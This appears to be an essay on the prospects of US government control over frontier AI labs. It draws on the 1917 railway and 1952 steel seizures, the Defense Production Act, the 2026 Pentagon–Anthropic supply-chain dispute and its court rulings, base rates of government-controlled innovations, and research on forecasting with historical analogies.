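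Unlike the virus, AI benefits millions of people. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrows Shumer's title, Neil Chilson and Frazier (2026) describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening illness and find the right experts. Dartmouth Health uses AI to pick out urgent messages from patients. Montana has passed a law limiting government interference with residents' use of AI, and other states are considering similar ones. Voters who benefit from AI would notice if the government switched off a model.

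Chilson and Frazier also admit that many people fear AI and that legislators feel pressure to restrict it. Politicians in 2026 hear both support for AI and fear of it, sometimes from the same person, whereas no constituency in March 2020 wanted more infections.

### What the pandemic did to emergency powers

Even if an AI crisis closely resembled COVID-19, the government would be acting in a country that had already been through the pandemic. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, had both said much the same that September. Lind thinks it is a mistake to regulate AI as one technology, because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and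 defence, and each field has its own rules.

"Covid panic" in the title is an effective insult only because many people now remember the emergency as an overreaction. Chilson and Frazier rely on the same memory when they write that the panicked behaviour of 2020 was badly calibrated even for a pandemic. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* goes further and accuses governments of silencing rival theories and letting temporary measures become permanent. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* cites the experts' record on COVID-19 as a reason to doubt them on AI. The claim that temporary measures became permanent is exaggerated for the United States, where most stay-at-home orders ended within months and the national emergency ended in April 2023.

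Brad Littlejohn, in *When the Music Stops*, also links the pandemic to distrust, but he faults institutions for acting too late. He thinks they ignored the virus for two months when they could have been calmly preparing people, and that the worst damage was to a society that already trusted its authorities too little. He wrote in 2025 that the country had likewise wasted three years when it could have been preparing for AI. So people who thought the government did too much in 2020 and people who thought it acted too late may both distrust it next time.

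These are columnists' opinions, but legislatures and courts have acted on similar ones. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws weakening public health powers by September 2021. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the CDC's national ban on evictions, and in January 2022 it blocked a rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests. In both cases the majority held that the agency had used an old law to claim more power than Congress had clearly granted. A president who tried to restrict AI labs under a law written for another purpose could expect the same argument.

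Apart from new spending, the US government responded to COVID-19 mostly with powers it already had. The emergency declarations, the orders to manufacturers and the fast authorization of vaccines all rested on older laws. The response was therefore closer to Lind's preference for existing law than the word "panic" implies. But the FDA had long had authority over vaccines, and no federal agency has comparable authority over the release of AI models.

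Resistance to emergency measures may also depend on whom they restrict. Lockdowns closed schools, churches and restaurants, which affected almost everyone. An order that delayed one lab's next training run would not restrict most voters, and some of those who hated the lockdowns might welcome it. It would be much easier to defend than an order that took away a chatbot voters use every day.

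## Seizures, compulsory orders and defence contracts

American presidents have sometimes taken over established, functioning industries, as Woodrow Wilson did with the railways in 1917 and Harry Truman did with most of the steel mills in 1952. People who doubt the Manhattan Project comparison often prefer these cases because a frontier lab, like a railway, is a working business with owners and customers. They also point to ordinary defence contracting, which has given the government considerable influence over companies it never bought.

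### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and by winter loaded freight cars were backed up around the eastern ports. The railway companies had set up a board to coordinate their trains voluntarily, but they were still competitors, and federal agencies marked so many shipments as urgent that the label became useless. On 26 December President Wilson announced that the government would take control of the railways two days later. Congress had already given the president this wartime power in an army spending act of August 1916, so he did not need a new law.

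Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railways as one system. He pooled freight cars, cut duplicate passenger trains, and raised wages and freight rates. Shareholders kept their shares, and in March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. Congress also required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The unions wanted the government to keep them, but Congress returned the lines on 1 March 1920. The takeover cost taxpayers roughly $1 billion.

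The railways are in one way a better model for AI than the atomic bomb. McAdoo got more out of existing equipment by pooling it, and Berg and Ho expect a national AI project to gain about half of its advantage the same way. The rent that the government paid the railways would be harder to copy. Under the 1918 formula, a company with no operating income would get no rent, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reported operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. If the labs got no rent, their investors would sue.

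### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, hours before the steelworkers' union was due to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman feared that a strike would cause a shortage of weapons. Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

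Truman had no statute to support the order. The Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto, allowed him to ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days, but Congress had rejected a proposal to add a power of seizure to it. The Defense Production Act at the time let the government take property, but Truman had not met its conditions, and his lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and said it could overrule him, but Congress did nothing.

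The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. He also wrote that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Truman returned the mills that day, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

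Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who tied the president's power to what Congress has done. A president has the most power when acting with the approval of Congress and the least when acting against its will. If Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and depends heavily on circumstances. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

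A president who seized a frontier lab without a new law would therefore probably lose in court, though perhaps too late to matter. Truman held the mills for 55 days. If the courts took as long to return a lab to its owners, officials could have copied the weights of every model by then. The lab could win its case and still lose control of its main product, a risk the steel companies did not face.

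### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress has narrowed the Defense Production Act since Truman's time. In 1953 it let four of the law's seven titles, or parts, expire, including the power to requisition property, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. The three remaining titles contain the powers that matter most for AI. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes these titles and a proposed rewrite.

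| Power | What the president can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities (Title I) | Put a government order ahead of a company's other orders | Routine in defence purchasing |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Make a company accept a contract, or direct where materials, services and facilities go | Rare since the Korean War, apart from medical supplies in the pandemic |
| Financial incentives (Title III) | Pay or lend to companies to expand production | Common under both parties |
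| Information (Title VII) | Require companies to report on their business | President Biden used it to make labs report on training and safety tests, under an order since rescinded |

None of these powers lets the president own a lab. The plan in *AI 2027* to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres would depend on the allocation power, which covers "facilities" but has never been seriously tested in this way.

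The act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to January and, in the annual defence bill, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap bill in August that included another extension, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap, which funds the government until 11 December. A scenario in which the president uses the act in 2028 assumes further renewals, a fairly safe assumption because Congress has renewed it more than 50 times.

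Presidents have come to use the Defense Production Act for many things besides war. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the act's funds to raise fuel production and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Both examples mostly concern subsidies, which companies welcome, so they are weak evidence that a president would use the act against a company that refused to cooperate.

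### Private companies with one main customer

Lockheed Martin is a private company, but the US government accounts for nearly three-quarters of its sales. Boeing, which also sells airliners, gets around two-fifths of its revenue from the government. Both companies came to depend on the government through contracts rather than seizure. During the Second World War and the Cold War, it bought aircraft and missiles that nobody else would have ordered, often lent the companies factories and tools, and paid them as the work went on. Lockheed still builds the F-35 fighter in a plant in Texas that the Air Force owns.

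Defence contractors must let government auditors check their costs, and their employees need clearances for secret work. Officials decide which foreign countries may buy the companies' products. They can also reshape the industry by changing what they order. In 1993, after the Cold War, Pentagon leaders told defence executives over dinner that there would not be enough work for them all. The companies merged, and by the Defense Department's count, 51 major aerospace and defence contractors eventually became five. The department encouraged the mergers but later opposed Lockheed's attempt to buy Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed gave up.

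Aschenbrenner expects the labs to have this kind of relationship with the Pentagon. But the government controls Lockheed by being almost its only customer, and it is a very small customer of the labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $25 million a quarter. That would have been about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A lab could lose such a contract with little harm, unless the government could also frighten away its other customers.

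### The case for soft nationalization

Forecasters who expect soft nationalization start from the size of the industry. By 2024 AI had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the leading labs are part of companies such as Google, which have built their plans around AI and could not easily hand over their AI divisions. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead. A single national project would therefore be expensive, would provoke lawsuits, and might slow the work it was meant to protect.

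Buying a whole company might also be unnecessary. A government worried about spies can impose security rules, and one worried about a dangerous model can require tests before release. On this view, officials start with the politically easiest measure that solves the immediate problem, and move to stronger ones as they grow more worried about national security. They combine measures as needed and buy a whole company only as a last resort.

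| Area | Light | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government work | Single contracts | Joint research, or models built for the military | Lab teams merged into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval before each run | A ban on some research |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel and on later jobs | Government employment |
| Ownership | Minority stake | Veto over major decisions, or a majority stake | Full purchase |

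The forecast sets no timetable, and the order holds only within each row. If foreign governments began luring away top researchers, for instance, officials might restrict travel and place permanent liaisons in the labs without changing their ownership. An alarming Chinese weapons programme could lead officials to demand security clearances and board seats. They would buy a company outright only if it had something like a method for designing unusually lethal viruses.

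This picture is more believable than a sudden merger of the labs, and the government's stake in Intel fits it. But it is hard to disprove. If contracts and reporting rules count as soft nationalization, the government has already softly nationalized banks, drug companies and airlines, and almost anything it does about AI will confirm the forecast. The prediction that officials try mild measures first is easier to test, and the Pentagon's actions in February 2026 provided a test.

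### The Pentagon's demand

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's military terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

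Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, kept exchanging drafts with him, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use".

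On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

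### What Hegseth could have compelled

The next day the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed the second threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He argues that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands.

The government could easily put the Pentagon first in line for Claude, because the priorities power clearly covers this. That would not have settled the dispute, though, because Anthropic was not refusing to serve the Pentagon.

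It is less clear whether the government could use the act to remove the restrictions from the contract. The government could argue that Claude would be the same product, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. Federal rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is broad.

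Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says that if Congress had meant the act to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court rejected pandemic rules for stretching old laws, and it recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on similar grounds. Forced retraining could also raise a free-speech problem if judges regard choosing a model's values as expression. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to allow. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the government would start with a better case against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple.

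A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. But Hegseth might not have needed to win in court because, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without any order. Other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The blacklisting

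Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, both have large defence contracts, so Hegseth's order could have shut the company down if enforced as written.

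Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March but did not use the Defense Production Act. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials kept working with the company. In April Anthropic briefed agencies on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

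Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing. One of the laws, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The company could not see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also found no law that let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work.

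The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law, a 2018 act with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the harm to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's view that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives. The judges accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model already in use. But they reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training.

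Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceit and subversion, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former officials from both parties made a similar point in October, telling the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA complained about the uncertainty for contractors.

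The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains void. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and had no final answer by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

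### Which precedent it resembles

The government stopped buying Anthropic's products but took nothing from the company. For three days the dispute had looked as if it might become another *Youngstown*, with a president compelling a private company during a military emergency and judges deciding whether Congress had allowed it. Anthropic did cite *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. This was the company's only major claim that Lin rejected outright, holding that it had not shown that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. *Youngstown* gives much weaker protection to a supplier losing government business than to an owner losing property.

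President Kennedy's quarrel with the steel industry in April 1962 is a closer match. U.S. Steel raised its prices after Kennedy had helped negotiate a modest wage deal, and several competitors followed. Kennedy denounced the companies in public, the Justice Department opened an investigation, and the Pentagon began to shift its orders to firms that had not raised prices. U.S. Steel gave in within three days, without Kennedy seizing anything or needing a new law.

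Anthropic held out, partly because the government was such a minor customer. But it told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars as defence contractors and related clients left. The government can therefore probably put the most pressure on a lab through the lab's customers and suppliers. Lin's ruling limits that pressure much more than it limits the Pentagon's own purchases.

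Soft nationalization predicts gradual escalation, but Hegseth moved in a week from a contract negotiation to one of the harshest measures available, which pushed the lab away from the government. The theory may still be right about the rest of the industry. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and any lab that wants defence work now knows what can happen if it refuses.

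Forecasters can also learn from the speed of the 2026 dispute. If the Pentagon gave a lab an ultimatum on 1 March 2028, the lab rejected it, and events followed the same timetable, the president would cut the lab off on 4 March and an appeals court would rule at the end of September. In 2026, Congress had passed no law settling the dispute by the time the appeals court ruled.

### Staff who can leave

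A government that seized a lab could lose the lab's researchers, a problem that Wilson and Truman did not face. A railway is mostly track and engines, and a government takeover gave most of its workers no reason to leave. The Defense Production Act can bind a company, but it cannot stop an engineer from resigning, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. A lab's researchers could find other work within days, and many have strong opinions about military uses of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' rival.

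The Pentagon's own arguments suggest that forcing an AI company to work for it would be unwise. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future model, and that officials could not trust the company to be honest about it. If that is a serious risk with a willing supplier, it would be worse with researchers who stayed only because they were ordered to. Officials could keep the existing weights, but the model would soon fall behind if nobody improved it.

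This objection is getting somewhat weaker. AI already does a growing share of the labs' research, and a government that had seized a strong enough model might need only a few cooperative experts to build the next one. Money would help recruit them. Plenty of scientists with doubts about the bomb worked on the Manhattan Project, although they believed they were racing Hitler to build it.

### Who should control the models

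Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes government control on broader grounds. He has long argued that people should not need official permission to develop new technology, because competition among many developers finds more uses and corrects more mistakes than a central plan. He also warns that strict control of computing power would require intrusive surveillance and concentrate power in the state. The Anthropic case gives him a good example if Lin is right that officials punished a critic when their only power over the lab was as a customer. They would have had far more power over a lab they owned.

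Aschenbrenner and others who think private control is untenable reply that elected governments are easier to restrain than chief executives. Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. He argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask.

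Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It supports compulsion only if there is no other supplier. In February 2026 Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many suppliers to choose from. If one lab moved far ahead of the rest and then refused the Pentagon's terms, officials could not solve the problem by switching suppliers, and the Defense Production Act would be much more tempting than a blacklist.

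## How often the government takes control, and how well analogies predict

People remember the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the railway takeover of 1917 because the government acted. Few remember the times when officials heard about an important invention and left it to its owners. The remembered cases are therefore unrepresentative, a problem statisticians call selection bias. A forecaster who reasons only from famous episodes will overestimate how often the government takes control, even if every fact about those episodes is correct.

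*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites nuclear weapons, space and telecommunications as technologies whose development the state led. Telecommunications is a poor example for the United States, where AT&T, a private company, ran most of the telephones for decades. The Post Office took over the network at the end of the First World War but returned it after a year.

### Technologies the government left alone

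The US government did not take over the aeroplane, the laser, the personal computer or the mobile phone, although all of them had obvious military uses. It also had a clear chance to control the transistor, which AT&T's Bell Labs invented in 1947. Bell Labs showed the device to military officers in June 1948, a week before announcing it publicly. The officers could have pressed for secrecy, but they let the announcement go ahead, and within a few years Bell Labs was licensing the design to other firms.

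Genetic engineering caused far more alarm. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The National Institutes of Health issued safety rules two years later, but they applied only to institutions it funded. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone else but passed none.

The US government was a funder or customer for most of these technologies. The armed forces, for instance, bought a large share of the first microchips. But the companies and universities kept control of the work.

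Triggers have the same problem as technologies. The attacks of September 2001 are a more famous precedent than the warnings officials ignored before them, so a list of famous triggers makes the government look quicker to respond than it is.

### A count of past innovations

A forecaster can reduce selection bias by listing important technologies before checking who controlled each one. The share that the government controlled is the base rate. Bill Anderson-Samways, who later co-wrote the report on the forecasting workshop, compiled such a list. It covers general-purpose technologies, ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

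A count based on his list covers 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023. The total is not a whole number because some entries have less than full weight. The US government counts as in control if, just before the technology first succeeded, it could make at least half the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Joint projects qualify if the government held half the power, but ordinary regulation does not. The automobile (1886), the laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) score 0, and the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer scores 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements. The scores add up to 7.7, or 28 per cent of the 27.5 innovations.

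Government control was more common during the two world wars and the Cold War than in other years, and more common for expensive projects than for others. A project counts as expensive if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal more than $1 billion today. The cost includes only spending by whoever finished the work.

| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share | 95% interval |
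|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15–47% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Expensive projects | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10–46% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate may lie when there are few cases:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

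Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For all the innovations together, p is 0.28 and n is 27.5, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in seven to nearly one in two.

The differences between the groups are even less certain. The interval for peacetime covers most of the interval for wartime, and the intervals for the two cost groups overlap just as much. The estimate that control is 1.8 times as common in wartime is based on about five wartime cases and about two from peacetime. The intervals are also too narrow, because they account for the small number of cases but not for mistakes in choosing or scoring them.

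Two adjustments to the 28 per cent barely move it. Suppose the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and that 30 per cent of later years are also cold-war years. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 56 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, so the calculation is:

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%) = 30%

Assuming a mostly peaceful future gives an estimate of 20 per cent. Counting each expensive project three times, because AGI will probably be expensive too, gives 31 per cent.

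The data show no clear decline in government control over time, but the sample is too small to rule one out. The American share of research spending among seven large economies did fall, from about 52 per cent in 1961 to 39 per cent in 2020.

The count also gives two figures of 22 per cent that are easy to confuse. Government employees finished 6.04 of the 27.5 innovations, which is 22 per cent of the full list. Contractors finished 1.67 of the 7.71 innovations that the government controlled, which is 22 per cent of those but only 6 per cent of all 27.5. The 6 per cent figure is therefore the starting point for estimating the chance that a private lab builds AGI under a government contract.

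Even that figure may be too low, because the count classifies people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, although private companies ran its main plants. If the bomb counts as one full case, reclassifying it as contractors' work raises the contractors' share of the government's innovations from 22 to about 35 per cent.

### The aeroplane and the genome

One critic objected to several of the scores. The aeroplane scored 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the US government during the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scored 0, although the government had started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. The critic also thought the list was arbitrary. It includes both nanotechnology, a whole field, and a single technique for extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. It has the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity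 or quantum mechanics.

The researcher who made the count replied that almost all the scores came from Anderson-Samways. He had credited the aeroplane to the Wright brothers, who had no government ties at the time. The researcher expected the scores to be about right on average, and said that other innovations were missing mostly for lack of time.

The critic answered that by this logic the government will never control AI, because a few scientists invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. This example is debatable, since the Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's work on neural networks in the 1950s. The researcher accepted that nobody knows which stage of development will be crucial for AGI, and suggested that a better study might score government control at each stage and give more weight to the stages that matter most for AGI.

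The two disputed scores are for the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and the completion of the human genome in 2003, both peacetime cases. Changing both from 0 to 1 raises the overall rate from 28 to 35 per cent. It also raises the peacetime rate from 19 to 36 per cent, slightly above the wartime rate, so the apparent effect of war disappears.

### Choosing the comparison

The forecasters and policy experts in the 2025 workshop saw a newer set of 35 innovations. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* leaves out inventions from other countries, such as the automobile, and international projects, such as the Human Genome Project. Excluding foreign inventions suits the question better, because the US government never had the chance to control them. The paper also uses the workshop's stricter definition of control, which requires the government to both direct the development and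 acquire the result.

| Kind of innovation | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

Frontier AI belongs in all five groups, so the answer depends heavily on which one a forecaster chooses. The group of most expensive projects is probably a worse comparison for AI than it once would have been. The workshop's organisers reasoned that governments lead such projects because no single private actor has as much money, but the threshold of 0.1 per cent of GDP is about $30 billion today, a small fraction of what the biggest technology companies now spend in a year. The figure for past AI systems may instead be too low, because that group includes only systems with more than 1,000 academic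 citations, which would exclude a secret government model.

Giving the five groups equal weight produced a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 per cent interval from 21 to 88 per cent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data, yet their average was still 34 per cent. They evidently thought AI differs from most of these cases. The Metaculus forecast in 2025 was lower still, at 13 per cent for a government project that develops "transformative AI".

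One participant noted that the government nationalized none of the 35 innovations midway through development. The Wilson interval for zero out of 35 runs from zero to about 10 per cent, so the participants' estimate of 4 per cent fits the record. Presidents did seize railways and steel mills, but those were long-established industries, so the seizures do not contradict the record. A frontier lab is unusual in being both a large business and the developer of an unfinished technology, so neither the innovations nor the seized industries are a complete analogy for it.

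### Vietnam and the lessons of Korea

Base rates ignore most of what makes a case distinctive. Analogies use those details, but they work only if the forecaster picks good ones. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how American officials chose analogies in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson decided in February to bomb North Vietnam and in July to send large numbers of ground troops.

Officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War and with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. A few preferred a comparison with France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Some historians have suspected that politicians use such comparisons only to sell decisions they have already made. Khong argues that the comparisons also shaped the decisions by helping officials define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate whether each option would work.

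Korea was the most influential comparison. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that China might join the war if the United States attacked North Vietnam too hard. That helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a large ground force over withdrawal or all-out war. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that the United States could end up like France. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo in June explaining why the French case did not apply. The Strategy Bridge's *A Strategist's Cast of Characters* suggests that the French case may have been the better guide. *Analogies at War* also found that officials held on to their analogies despite mounting evidence against them.

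People often choose analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities", in Khong's words. Hornstein (2021) quotes him in *Afghanistanization* and uses his work to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. People also tend to choose cases that come easily to mind. Both habits make people more likely to choose the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, since it was a secret race to build a dangerous technology and nearly everyone has heard of it.

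Khong's findings mean that even a bad analogy can help forecasters predict policy if the officials in charge believe it. For example, although the Energy Department's talk of a new Manhattan Project is weak evidence that AI resembles the atomic bomb, it is some evidence of how the department will think in a crisis.

### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught government officials at Harvard and wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help them use history better. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they were responding to haphazard uses of history that had contributed to policy disasters at home and abroad. Their method starts with three lists about the present situation: what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. For each past case that comes to mind, officials then write down how it resembles the present and how it differs.

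One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new flu strain in February, health officials thought of the pandemic of 1918, which had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the programme because some recipients had developed a rare form of paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then.

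A list of differences would have included the fact that the strain had not spread beyond one army base. Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would make officials change the plan. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked this at a meeting that March, but nobody gave him a proper answer.

### Experiments with structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether a similar discipline makes forecasts more accurate. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised most of them, and emailed them to experts. In one conflict, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, nurses threatened to strike, and in a third, a telecommunications company made a hostile bid for a rival. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes for the experts to choose from.

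Some experts only made a prediction. Others first listed as many similar cases as they could, described how each was like and unlike the conflict, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. They also matched each case's outcome to one of the options. The researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert predicted something else.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
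|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 28% |
| Expert judgement alone | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more analogies, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. Forecasts based on them were right 92 per cent of the time for the dam, compared with 50 per cent for unaided experts, but only 8 per cent of the time for the takeover. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for structured analogies.

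Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the cases with colleagues improved the experts' results. The experts did worse when they overrode their own analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert predicted something that the listed analogies did not imply, the expert was right 25 per cent of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Green and Armstrong published the same main results in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2007).

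The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, in a subgroup that Green and Armstrong identified when they analysed the results. The experts chose whether to take part, and those who could recall several cases may simply have known more about conflicts. Eight disputes, several about pay or business deals, are a small sample for judging a method of predicting government policy on a new technology.

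The results still support looking for more than one precedent when writing a scenario, and being suspicious of the urge to ignore what the others imply. Asking people who took part in past interventions would also help. Forecasts based on an expert's own experience, or that of someone close to them, were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those based on cases known only from other people's accounts. Officials who bought bank shares in 2008 or vaccines in 2020 can still be asked, unlike those who ran the Manhattan Project.

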